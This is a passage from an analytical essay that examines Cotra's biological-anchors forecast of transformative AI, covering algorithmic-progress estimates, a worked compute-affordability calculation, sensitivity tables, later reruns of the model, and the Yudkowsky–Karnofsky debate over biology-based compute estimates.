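Changes in network design can't easily explain a gain of 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient. Ho found this hard to believe because the two designs aren't that different. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, suggests gains of up to 3× from mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5× from five smaller changes together, and perhaps 2× from tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out, for a combined gain of less than 9×.

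Better training data probably accounts for much of the rest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small-scale experiment comparing gains from better model design with gains from better data. For design, they went from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a later open model. For data, they went from a 2019 collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted to a 2025 collection drawn from the whole web, with a trained filter to pick out the most useful text. Better data gave the larger gain, but they called it naive to conclude that the design work had mattered much less.

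Whether data gains count towards Cotra's requirement depends on where the data comes from. A better filter for web pages reduces the compute needed for any training run, including the first transformative one. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an ability from an existing model, but not to train the first model with that ability, which is what Cotra's forecast is about. For example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of a larger language model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute, but BERT had to be trained first.

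The study by Ho and colleagues leaves out post-training, the training that follows next-word prediction. Individual post-training techniques have typically improved models as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, according to a 2023 estimate that Epoch AI cites, but developers publish too little about the compute they spend on this stage for anyone to measure a trend. Part of the gain comes from letting models think for longer when they run, which raises the cost of each answer. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given benchmark performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. That figure covers the price of running models, including savings from cheaper chips, and doesn't measure training compute.

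### Does progress on benchmarks carry over?

Cotra's original reason for a discount still applies, since all the later studies also use benchmarks or text prediction. Developers can tune models to do well on a benchmark without improving them as much at real work. Ho thought this should make people only slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates, because models do generalise to some extent. METR has found that models are weaker on work that a computer can't check, and a virtual human would have to do a lot of that work.

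However, defending Cotra's numbers now requires a much larger discount on measured progress. Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months, so Cotra's halving time of two to three years implies that between 44% and 67% of measured progress, counted in halvings, carries over to a transformative model. Ho and colleagues found a halving time of eight months, which lowers that share to between 22% and 33%. If half of the progress Ho and colleagues measured carried over, the compute requirement would halve every 16 months, the rate Cotra started from before she slowed it down.

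### When AI does the research

A constant halving time also assumes that researchers keep finding improvements at about the same pace. That was a reasonable simplification in 2020, but Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI systems have already changed the pace. She discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic, which found that the company's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. The investigators concluded that AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

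If overall progress doubled in speed while training compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress must have more than doubled in speed. Let *c* be the yearly growth from compute and *a* the earlier yearly growth from algorithms, both on a logarithmic scale. The new growth from algorithms is then 2(*a* + *c*) − *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times the old growth. Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 times corresponds to compute having contributed between half as much as algorithms and the same amount. If algorithms had been improving threefold a year, progress 2.5 times faster would be about 16-fold a year.

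She then estimated how much faster the researchers must be working. They also need compute for experiments, so discoveries speed up by less than their work does. If work and experiments matter equally, the researchers would have to work about four to nine times faster. By now that might be perhaps ten times, since faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

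Most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative is redacted, and Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, hasn't seen it. The finding also covers only one company and one year. But it points to an effect that the 2020 model can't represent, because its algorithmic progress depends only on the date. If better AI models speed up research, the halving time should shrink as they improve.

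How far this can go depends partly on the same scale effects. If many gains appear only in larger training runs, AI researchers can't get them without more chips, however fast they work. Ho thinks this will probably prevent a runaway acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects scale effects to matter much less, because companies probably compare each new model with their own algorithms from the past year, and compute grows only a few-fold in that time. In Davidson's example, which uses made-up numbers, a threefold yearly gain shrinks only to 2.5-fold when the new algorithms have to run on the previous year's compute. Companies could settle the question by publishing their own figures for that comparison.

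## Which assumptions move the forecast date most?

Cotra's model compares the largest affordable training run with every possible training requirement. Following a single requirement through the years shows which inputs matter. The medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is a good one to follow because it lies near the middle of her distribution.

### One crossing, step by step

Cotra's inputs put the largest training run in 2025 at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Budgets then grow by 41% a year and price-performance by 32%. Spending reaches its cap in about 2043, after which it can grow only as fast as the economy.

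The calculation here assumes that the compute requirement halves every three years from 2020. Cotra used a faster halving time of two years for this anchor and limited the total gain to 1,000-fold. The slower rate doesn't reach that limit until about 2050, which makes the effect of each change easier to see.

| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | Largest run (FLOP) | Requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
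| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10³³ |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 9 × 10³² |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³² |
| 2045 | $470 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 4.9 × 10³¹ | 9.3 × 10³¹ |
| 2046 | $490 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 6.6 × 10³¹ | 7.4 × 10³¹ |
| 2047 | $500 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 9.0 × 10³¹ | 5.9 × 10³¹ |

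The training run becomes affordable in 2046. In 2025 it would need about 24 million times as much computation as the biggest spender would buy. The gap shrinks by a factor of 2.35 a year until 2043 and by a factor of 1.7 a year after that.

With Cotra's settings for this anchor, the date is 2043. Her full model has a later median, 2052, partly because each of the anchors with lower compute estimates has a tail of outcomes that require far more compute, and the model leaves 10% of the probability unassigned to any date.

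### Changing one input at a time

The next table repeats the calculation with one change in each row. It omits the limit on algorithmic gains unless a row includes it.

| Change | Year of crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 2046 |
| Requirement ten times smaller | 2042 |
| Requirement ten times larger | 2050 |
| Short-horizon median, 10³¹ FLOP | 2035 |
| Long-horizon median, 10³⁸ FLOP | 2061 |
| FLOP per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, as since 2023 | 2042 |
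| FLOP per dollar doubles every 4.1 years, as the superforecasters expected | 2052 |
| Spending grows 2.4-fold a year, as since 2016 | 2046 |
| Spending doubles every 8.4 years, as the superforecasters expected | 2054 |
| Spending cap of 0.1% of GDP | 2050 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, up to 1,000-fold in total | 2043 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, with no limit | 2032 |

A tenfold error in the computation requirement moves the forecast date by about four years, which is modest given how hard it is to estimate the brain's computation even to within a factor of ten. But Cotra's uncertainty about the effective horizon length was far larger than a factor of ten, and moving from the short-horizon median to the long-horizon median delays the date by 26 years.

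Faster spending growth doesn't change the 2046 date, because budgets reach the cap by then either way. If spending grows 2.4-fold a year, they reach it about a decade earlier. This matters for lower compute requirements, and the short-horizon requirement becomes affordable in about 2031 instead of 2035. Spending growth therefore affects the probabilities for the early years much more than the median.

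Assuming faster algorithmic progress moves the forecast date most, but only if the limit on total algorithmic progress is also removed. With the limit, algorithms stop improving in 2026, and after that only cheaper chips and bigger budgets bring the required training run closer. Removing the limit brings the date forward by another 11 years. By 2032, algorithms would be nearly 800,000 times as efficient as in 2020, and the required run would take about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP and cost $13 billion at Cotra's prices.

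Nobody knows whether algorithms can improve that much.

### Cotra's conservative and aggressive forecasts

Cotra published two alternative forecasts alongside her best guess. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a forum post that examines the forecasts Karnofsky relied on, compares the three:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
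| Probability by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

The conservative median is 40 years later than the best guess, but the aggressive one is only ten years earlier. This may be because pessimistic inputs delay the date by more than equally optimistic ones bring it forward. In the worked crossing, a tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by about 2.7 years while budgets are still growing quickly, 4.3 years once spending reaches the cap, and 7.5 years once algorithms reach their limit as well.

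The conservative and aggressive forecasts don't form a confidence interval, because Cotra didn't say how likely she thought each one was. Readers could learn from the aggressive forecast that early dates were possible, but not how likely they were. Giving these two forecasts and her best guess equal weight would raise the probability of transformative AI by 2036 only from 18% to 22%.

### The tournament's inputs

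The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament answered questions about prices, spending and algorithms, but not about the training requirement. Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model and left the rest unchanged, including Cotra's limits on algorithmic gains.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
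| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The aggressive and conservative rows roughly correspond to a 90% confidence interval for the group's median answers. The experts' answers gave similar results, except that their most aggressive inputs produced a 51% probability by 2050.

Hadshar found that the growth rate of spending explained more of the difference between the superforecasters' forecast and Cotra's than any other input, followed by the rate at which computation gets cheaper. The affordability calculation gives the same order. With the superforecasters' median inputs and Cotra's 1,000-fold limit, a run of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP becomes affordable in about 2081. Using Cotra's spending figures instead brings that forward to 2051, while using only her price figures brings it to about 2065.

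The superforecasters expected the compute requirement to halve every 1.6 years, faster than Cotra did, but this barely moved the forecast date. They were asked about image recognition, so Hadshar also tried a slower rate to account for the difference between that and transformative AI, but this did not significantly change the results.

The limits on algorithmic gains are a likely reason. If algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every 1.6 years, it reaches the 1,000-fold limit in 16 years, and a somewhat slower rate still reaches it long before 2081. Without the limit, the superforecasters' inputs would put the crossing in about 2052. The 2090 date therefore depends heavily on an assumption that tournament participants were never asked about.

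The superforecasters' inputs imply a probability of about 35% that transformative AI arrives by 2070, but their median answer to a direct survey question was 3.75%. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Hadshar thinks the superforecasters would probably have rejected some of the model's assumptions.

Their answers were also inconsistent, since they gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, lower than their figure for 2070. They gave a 13% chance by 2070 of AI that can cheaply replace human labour or that transforms the economy as profoundly. So part of their disagreement with Cotra was about whether AI with human abilities would make the economy grow that fast, which her model doesn't address.

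### Hobbhahn's rerun

Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reran the model in 2022 with inputs that seemed more realistic to him. He got a median of 2036, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 75% chance by 2052.

Hobbhahn made two main changes to Cotra's assumptions. Hobbhahn assumed that a transformative model would do about a third as much computation per subjective second as the brain, rather than ten times as much, partly because a machine can learn from far more data than a person. Hobbhahn also assumed that the compute requirement would halve every 1.3 to 1.6 years, which is faster than Cotra assumed.

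The first change lowers Cotra's figure by one and a half orders of magnitude. In the training formula, compute grows roughly as the 1.8th power of network size, so the requirement falls by 2.7 orders of magnitude, to about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. In the worked crossing, this moves the date from 2046 to 2038. Faster algorithms alone would move it only to 2043, because of the limit. Both changes together move it to 2034, close to Hobbhahn's median.

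The two changes reinforce each other. A smaller compute requirement becomes affordable before algorithmic progress reaches its 1,000-fold limit, so a faster rate of progress still makes the forecast date earlier.

Hobbhahn also changed the weights, although this mattered less. The evolution anchor fell from 10% to 3% and the genome anchor from 10% to 1%, while the lifetime anchor rose from 5% to 10%. Hobbhahn pushed the date later by assuming that the price of computation would fall more slowly than Cotra expected. Hobbhahn withdrew that assumption in 2023 because the data behind it ignored the savings from the lower-precision arithmetic that AI chips use.

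Hobbhahn listed disagreements with the report before adjusting the model, so the earlier date was not chosen in advance. But a model with this many adjustable inputs can produce almost any date between 2030 and 2100, so readers have to judge each input separately. Hobbhahn's choice of network size was as much a guess as Cotra's. Hobbhahn also estimated a 10% probability that enough compute would be available by 2025. That year has passed without transformative AI, but this is weak evidence against the rerun, because Hobbhahn allowed up to four years between affording a model and seeing its effects.

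Hobbhahn's more general complaint was that the model is overconfident. Cotra used a probability distribution for the compute requirement but a single fixed number for the rate at which computation gets cheaper and for each anchor's rate of algorithmic progress, so her forecast includes no uncertainty about these rates. Hobbhahn's rerun had the same flaw. He tried to correct for it by hand in a separate personal estimate, which was more spread out and had a median of 2041.

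### Crox's scorecard

In 2025 John Crox compared the forecasts of Cotra's model and its 2023 successor by Tom Davidson, which lets AI speed up its own development, with Epoch AI's measurements and its projections for the next few years. Their forecasts had effective compute growing about 3.6-fold a year, but Crox's figure for actual growth was 10.7-fold, according to Astral Codex Ten.

The number 3.6 also appears in the scorecard as the measured growth of physical compute, before counting better algorithms. The two have nothing to do with each other:

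| | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | about 2.8× a year | 1.3× a year | 3.6× a year |
| Measured | 3.6× a year | 3.0× a year | 10.7× a year |

The 2.8 comes from dividing 3.6 by 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall, and spending, prices and longer training runs account for the rest.

A threefold difference in annual growth moves the date by about ten years. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, which is about 11.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon median. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in about 21 years, by 2041, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in 11 years, by 2031.

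The worked calculation gives nearly the same crossing date if it starts from Cotra's 2025 figure. With threefold algorithmic gains since 2020 and 10.7-fold growth from 2025, the crossing comes in 2030. The training run would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP and cost around $200 billion at Cotra's prices. This is within her 1% spending cap, but somebody would have to pay for it within the next four years.

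Fast growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. With Cotra's inputs, the three neural network medians give dates from 2035 to 2061, which contradicts Astral Codex Ten's argument that the differences between horizon lengths hardly matter next to algorithmic progress. But at growth of 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by only about a year. The short-horizon median would become affordable in about 2027, three years before the medium-horizon one. The long-horizon median would follow in about 2034 if spending could keep pace, but that single run would cost several trillion dollars.

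The scorecard is also the source of the claim that Davidson's model, with corrected inputs, gives a date of about 2030 for AI that can do essentially all economic work. In Crox's calculation, correcting the growth rates upward only moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also re-estimated what 2024 AI systems could do, at about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. This lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, and by itself moved the date to 2032.

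Together, the two changes gave a forecast of late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth in budgets and research, and for more and less optimistic inputs, and got an average of 2030, with scenarios between 2026 and 2035. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% figure was hard to support with data, so the 2030 date depends on a judgement about how useful AI already was as well as on measured trends.

### Is the model only Moore's law?

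nostalgebraist argued that the model is mostly a restatement of one assumption: that Moore's law continues, so computation keeps getting cheaper for decades. Given that assumption, enough computation for transformative AI must eventually become affordable, even if the method is as wasteful as repeating evolution. The anchors then add detail without adding much support.

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model is still useful because it calculates when the computation will be affordable under those assumptions. He added that AI seems on track to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption that it would continue ended up mattering little.

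The worked example partly supports both of them. If the price of computation stops falling in 2025 and everything else stays the same, the date moves from 2046 to about 2069. If algorithmic gains also stop at Cotra's 1,000-fold limit, it moves beyond 2200, because only GDP growth can close the gap after 2050. So nostalgebraist's argument is largely correct about the model with its 2020 inputs.

With threefold algorithmic gains and no limit, the same price freeze delays the crossing only from 2032 to 2034. Moore's law hardly matters in this version because better algorithms and larger budgets close the gap without it.

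nostalgebraist had also questioned, almost in passing, how far to trust Cotra's forecast for algorithmic progress. Alexander thought that this side remark identified the real problem. In his view nostalgebraist was wrong about which input mattered but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers that nobody has examined closely.

### Why the early dates got less than 10%

Many forecasts now put human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra's best guess gave only about an 8% chance by 2030, and Astral Codex Ten points out that even when she varied the inputs, she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

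The low figure follows from the fixed rates, because with them Cotra's model can produce an early date only if the training requirement is small. The largest training run in the model in 2030 is about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. By then, algorithms need 7 to 32 times less compute than in 2020, depending on the anchor, so this run could train any model that would have needed up to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Only the lifetime anchor, which has 5% of the weight, has a median requirement below that, and only the low tails of the other anchors fall below it. Cotra had also reduced the probability of requirements below 10²⁷ FLOP.

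If algorithms improve threefold a year without a limit, the 2030 training run would be equivalent to about 5 × 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This exceeds the medians of both the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together have 25% of the weight, so the probability of transformative AI by 2030 would be roughly a quarter. If Cotra had given this faster progress a one-in-three chance and otherwise kept her own rates, her forecast for 2030 would have been about 14% instead of 8%.

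Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis, with distributions for the rates as Hobbhahn wanted, might have shown how important algorithmic progress was. The analysis would have needed to vary the limit on algorithmic progress as well as its rate. Raising only the rate, to threefold a year, moves the medium-horizon median from 2046 to 2043, and someone who saw that result could easily have concluded that algorithmic progress was a minor input.

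## Can facts about brains and evolution tell us what AI will need?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) that nobody can learn from brains or evolution how much computation human-level AI will need, however carefully they do the sums. The essay is a dialogue in which he argues with an imaginary Moravec, an internet user who has added up the computation in evolution, and a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy.

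### An unknown key and an unknown lock

Yudkowsky wrote that the arrival date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Computing power grows smoothly, but nobody can measure the growth of knowledge well, and the relation between knowledge and the computation required is almost completely unknown.

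He illustrated this with a joke law that says the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even someone who knew the law was exactly true couldn't say when the danger would arrive without knowing today's minimum. In his view, Moravec and Cotra had the same gap in their forecasts and filled it with a number from biology.

Yudkowsky criticized using the brain's computation to forecast AI by applying the same reasoning to electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know how a body turns food into nerve signals and how a chip uses current, and the two processes have very little in common. Yudkowsky thought computation looks like a better yardstick only because nobody knows how the brain uses it or how the first human-level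 AI will.

He was also confident that a skilled enough designer could build a human-level mind with less computation than the brain uses. A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do most of its work in parallel, while a chip can do billions of operations a second in sequence. Some tasks that take little computation in sequence take far more in parallel. To illustrate how much knowledge could reduce the computation needed, he imagined a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

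Yudkowsky expected researchers, who look for the cheapest method, to find a new kind before anyone paid for a brain-sized training run. Researchers had used other methods before. Early chess programs searched through possible moves. In 2007 the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 statistical models, because nobody then knew how to get better results by putting the same effort into one large model. Enormous training runs came later, and Moravec had no way to foresee them in 1988.

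Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years, and Yudkowsky checked this rate against history. If it were right, researchers should be able to match GPT-2 with methods from before the transformer and about twice the compute. They should also be able to match AlphaGo, the first program to play Go at a professional level, with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the compute. He found both implausible. Later measurements support him on GPT-2, since Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer far more than twice as efficient as the older LSTM.

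He added that forecasts of this kind had a bad record. The writer Charles Platt had observed that people always predict strong AI will arrive thirty years after the forecast. Cotra's median in 2020 was about 2050, which was also about thirty years away.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, answered that most of this criticism concerns assumptions Cotra hadn't made. She had written that her estimate could be useful even if transformative AI came from a method unrelated to modern machine learning, because by the time her route became affordable, somebody might well have used it or found a cheaper route. Karnofsky used the model mainly to set bounds on when transformative AI would arrive.

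He also thought Yudkowsky was too confident that a new paradigm would take over. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade. The field had changed methods more often before 2012, but probably because it was making less progress.

Karnofsky said he would take a forecast based on the brain's 20 watts seriously only if several things were true. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power. It would have to be starting to see and recognise speech just as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's, and to have shown insect-like abilities at around insect-like power. There would also have to be no better measure available. He thought computation met the equivalent conditions.

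Power use can't be what determines a network's performance, because a developer who trains the same network on a chip that uses half the power gets the same network. Scaling laws do link computation directly to performance, but only for neural networks. The link to brains rests on rough comparisons, such as the one Cotra makes between AlphaStar and a honeybee.

In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past AI forecasts and agreed that they didn't closely match Platt's law, which says that forecasts always put AI about thirty years away. The fit looked better after he dropped every forecast later than 2100, which he called "super arbitrarily" choosing the data. The median forecast was then 25 years away, compared with 32 for Cotra's.

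The record of failure is also weaker than Yudkowsky made it sound. In his dialogue, Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010, which Paul Christiano called a probable misreading in the comments on the essay. Moravec's prediction in his 1988 book *Mind Children* was that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's speed before 2010 and a $1,000 computer would do so by 2030, and Christiano took him to expect large effects from AI somewhere between those dates. Kokotajlo checked the book and found that Moravec predicted machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, by 2038, which is still in the future.

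One commenter objected to Karnofsky that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in different ways, so Cotra needed to show that the computation used by one search is evidence of how much the other needs. Karnofsky replied that a difference between the searches doesn't refute his guess that researchers will need no more computation than evolution did. Another commenter added that the two searches aren't independent, since researchers study brains and copy from them.

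A character representing Open Philanthropy in Yudkowsky's dialogue asks how the estimate can be both meaningless and predictably too high. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that." He argues that the calculation provides very little information about when transformative AI will arrive. Separately, his own view of AI leads him to think the forecast date is too late.

He offered people who insisted on using biology an argument for the second claim. Someone in 1960 with unlimited computing power and no idea how brains work could have got human-level AI only by rerunning something like evolution. He argued that gradient descent had since cut the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and that more knowledge would bring it closer to the computation needed to run a single brain. This is a reason to expect the requirement to fall, but it gives no estimate of how fast. It also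 implies that forecasts based on biology put AI too late, whereas Moravec's error was to expect it too soon, as Alexander noted in his 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten.

### Which claims does the forecast need?

Cotra's argument doesn't require brains and neural networks to work alike, because Carlsmith's figure is only an amount of computing power that is probably enough to match the brain's abilities. It also doesn't require the first transformative model to have 300 trillion parameters, as long as somebody could have built one that way for the estimated price. She could even drop the evolution, genome and lifetime anchors, which together have a quarter of the weight.

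Her argument does depend on the claim that a very large network, trained roughly as developers train networks now, would be transformative. She gave this about an 80% chance for training runs up to the size of the long-horizon anchor. Yudkowsky thought it was probably false, and suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. The difference between brains and machines doesn't settle this disagreement. Karnofsky called a slightly looser version of her claim, which allows for new ideas and decades more work, "tentative and probably true."

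Cotra left out some routes to transformative AI that would need less computation, and she also left out some delays. To get a median date, she has to assume that these omissions roughly cancel out. She had no measurement of either, and described her judgement as "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations."

Most of the model does not depend on biology. Someone could assume a requirement of 10³³ FLOP and use Cotra's estimates of prices, budgets and algorithmic progress to work out when it becomes affordable. Biology is the reason to choose 10³³ and not 10²⁸ or 10⁴⁰. If Yudkowsky is right, that reason fails, but the rest of the calculation is unaffected.

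### Birds, planes and a ship the size of the Moon

Kokotajlo's January 2021 post *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes a case where a number from biology did predict a date. He suspected that powered flight required an engine with about the same power-to-weight ratio as bird muscle, and he found that the Wright brothers' engine was close. He then hired a research assistant to collect figures for earlier engines, and the trend reached the level of bird muscle at about the time of the first powered flight. Engine power seems to have determined the decade in which this happened, though the Wrights' insight and wind-tunnel experiments may have determined who flew first.

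He was mainly answering people who thought AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient. Even if a simple network ten times the size of the brain were enough, evolution would still have produced the brain we have, because complicated instincts and specialised parts burden an animal less than a much bigger brain or a longer childhood. Finding such instincts and parts in the brain is therefore almost no evidence that a machine needs them.

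Kokotajlo wrote that such an argument works only if someone shows that AI needs the property and that researchers won't find it soon after they have enough computation. He thought the best candidate was learning from little data. He sketched a version of that argument and thought it was good, but he didn't accept it, because people in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight required a bird's energy efficiency or control in the air.

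Kokotajlo called the aeroplane "weak evidence" and wanted to see more cases where people tried to copy something from nature. It is a single case, and he chose it knowing how it had turned out. Alexander's 2022 review invents a case in which a comparison with nature gives a bad forecast. A Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too, once they are as big as the Moon. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long. The scientist assumes that ships double in length every 18 years and that the Moon is 350 kilometres across, a figure Alexander allows could be off by a factor of ten, and predicts that ships will travel through space in 2052.

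The two calculations have the same form, but the one based on power-to-weight ratio gave a sensible answer because that ratio determines whether a machine can stay in the air, while a ship's length has nothing to do with leaving the Earth. Scaling laws suggest that computation is more like engine power than ship length. They don't show that a machine needs as much computation as a brain does, and planes need far more energy than birds do.

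### Does more computation reliably buy more ability?

Yudkowsky's critics in the comments mostly defended the focus on computation rather than the comparisons with biology. Carl Shulman, who had written with Bostrom about the computation in evolution, argued that computing power for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few. He concluded that computation was the biggest source of change and deserved the most attention in a forecast. Vanessa Kosoy asked how this could be right, since no amount of computation would let a scripted chatbot from the 1960s compete with GPT-3.

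Mark Xu answered that each method has a range in which more computation helps. Within that range, old and new methods do about equally well. Beyond it, the old method stops improving, and the main benefit of a new one is that it can use more computation. According to Christiano's figures for chess, a team with modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less computation than the winner did, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by well over 1,000 times. But old software could hardly reach the standard of 2015 on any hardware, so software looks far more important if the target is recent performance.

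Alexander was persuaded that once enough computation is available, researchers find a method that can use it. For this reason, and because of Christiano's comparisons of technology with nature, he concluded that he would not make "an update of literally zero" on reading Cotra's report. Kosoy pointed out that Xu's picture doesn't help the neural network anchors, because today's methods could reach their limit well before networks are the size of a brain, and whatever replaces them could need a very different amount of computation.

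Jacob Cannell made a bolder argument for a link between brains and machines. Cannell ranked eight brains or brain regions and nine artificial networks by ability, and found that the order roughly followed the total computation each had used to learn. Some of the figures were:

| System | Operations used in learning |
|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
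| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Language areas of the human brain | 10²⁴ |
| Whole human brain | 10²⁵ |

From this, Cannell concluded in 2022 that human-level AI had about a 75% chance of arriving by 2032. GPT-4 passed the human figure for computation the next year, and GPT-6 Astra used nearly a hundred times as much.

The pattern is suggestive, but it depends on how the systems are ranked. There is no obvious way to rank a network that plays Go against a lizard or a cat, and commenters disputed Cannell's claim that a network trained to play Minecraft was about as capable as a cat. Cannell's list also includes the computers that secured the Ethereum cryptocurrency, which did 5 × 10²⁸ operations without learning anything. The rule applies only to networks that are flexible and efficient enough, and Yudkowsky objected that nobody can forecast when researchers will know how to build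 those.

Cannell agreed with part of that complaint, writing in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that Cotra had spread her probability over many anchors with a poor basis in engineering. Cannell added that the important advances change how performance scales with computation and don't arrive at a steady rate.

Differences between brains and machines can also suggest that transformative AI will need much less computation. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* assumes that the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different from a deep neural network's, so there is no reason to expect the same scaling laws. Cotra had doubted the lifetime anchor largely because deep networks need so much data. If researchers worked out the brain's algorithm, that doubt wouldn't apply, and training could take about as much computation as a brain performs during childhood. Nobody has built such a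 system, so this remains only a possibility.

### Was the method vindicated?

In February 2026 Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra had been mostly right on this question. He wrote that progress since 2020 had come from building giant data centers, that better methods had worked like a multiplier on computation, and that no paradigm shift had made the measurements useless. He saw only one break in the trends after 2020, in 2024, when developers found that models do better if they think for longer before answering. He judged this too small to count.

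One writer disagreed with Alexander in a published reply, arguing that longer thinking was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant, because it gave developers a new way to turn computation into ability. A commenter defended Cotra, arguing that having an AI think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

The two sides can't settle this by asking whether a paradigm shift happened, because neither said beforehand what would count as one. But Yudkowsky did write that even a modest advance within deep learning would make Cotra's calculations obsolete if it more than halved computing costs every two years. The halving time that Ho and colleagues measured for text prediction is well under two years. That improvement came from many changes together, but the effect on the forecast is the same. Alexander's claim that progress followed computation is also only half true, because in his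 own figures better algorithms contributed nearly as much to yearly growth as extra computation did.

Yudkowsky was right about where the forecast was weak. In his dialogue, he singles out the rate of algorithmic progress as the number that could have been adjusted to put the date thirty years away. His explanation of the weakness was less accurate, because he thought nobody could graph this kind of knowledge, and researchers have since graphed it, though with wide margins of error.

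His other guesses did less well. His prediction that the GPT design would stop improving hasn't had a proper test, because developers changed the design and added new kinds of training, and nobody has trained a network the size of a brain. But neural networks trained by gradient descent have far surpassed GPT-4, with up to 50 times its compute. He also gave mixture-of-experts as an example of a technique that might undercut Cotra's estimate, though he said he didn't expect much from it. Developers including DeepSeek adopted it, but the estimated gains are no more than about threefold.

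Yudkowsky had reasoned that AI would come before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better. Alexander thought this was "basically on the mark" and that the deep learning half had come true. The reply went further and declared Yudkowsky right and Cotra wrong. Both verdicts are early, since transformative AI hasn't arrived and we can only compare Cotra's date with what people now expect. Yudkowsky's forecast is also hard to score because in 2021 he declined to name a year and said only that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

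Cotra's successes don't test the biological anchors either. She came close on the growth of training compute, but she based that forecast on chip prices and company budgets. She used the anchors only to estimate how much compute a transformative model needs. Alexander's evidence for them was that they fit how far AI has come and how much further it "subjectively feels" AI has to go.

According to the reply, a sensible number produced from many rough guesses can mislead. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is usually within a factor of five of the true value. Quick estimates often work for this reason, but they fail if one of the guesses has no connection to reality.

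Cotra's model gives a date near 2030 with corrected growth rates, but this is also a weak test of its estimated compute requirement. With growth that fast, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about a year, so almost any guess near the middle of Cotra's range would have given a date that looks reasonable today.

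## Does the model give a date, an upper bound, or an amount that would be enough?

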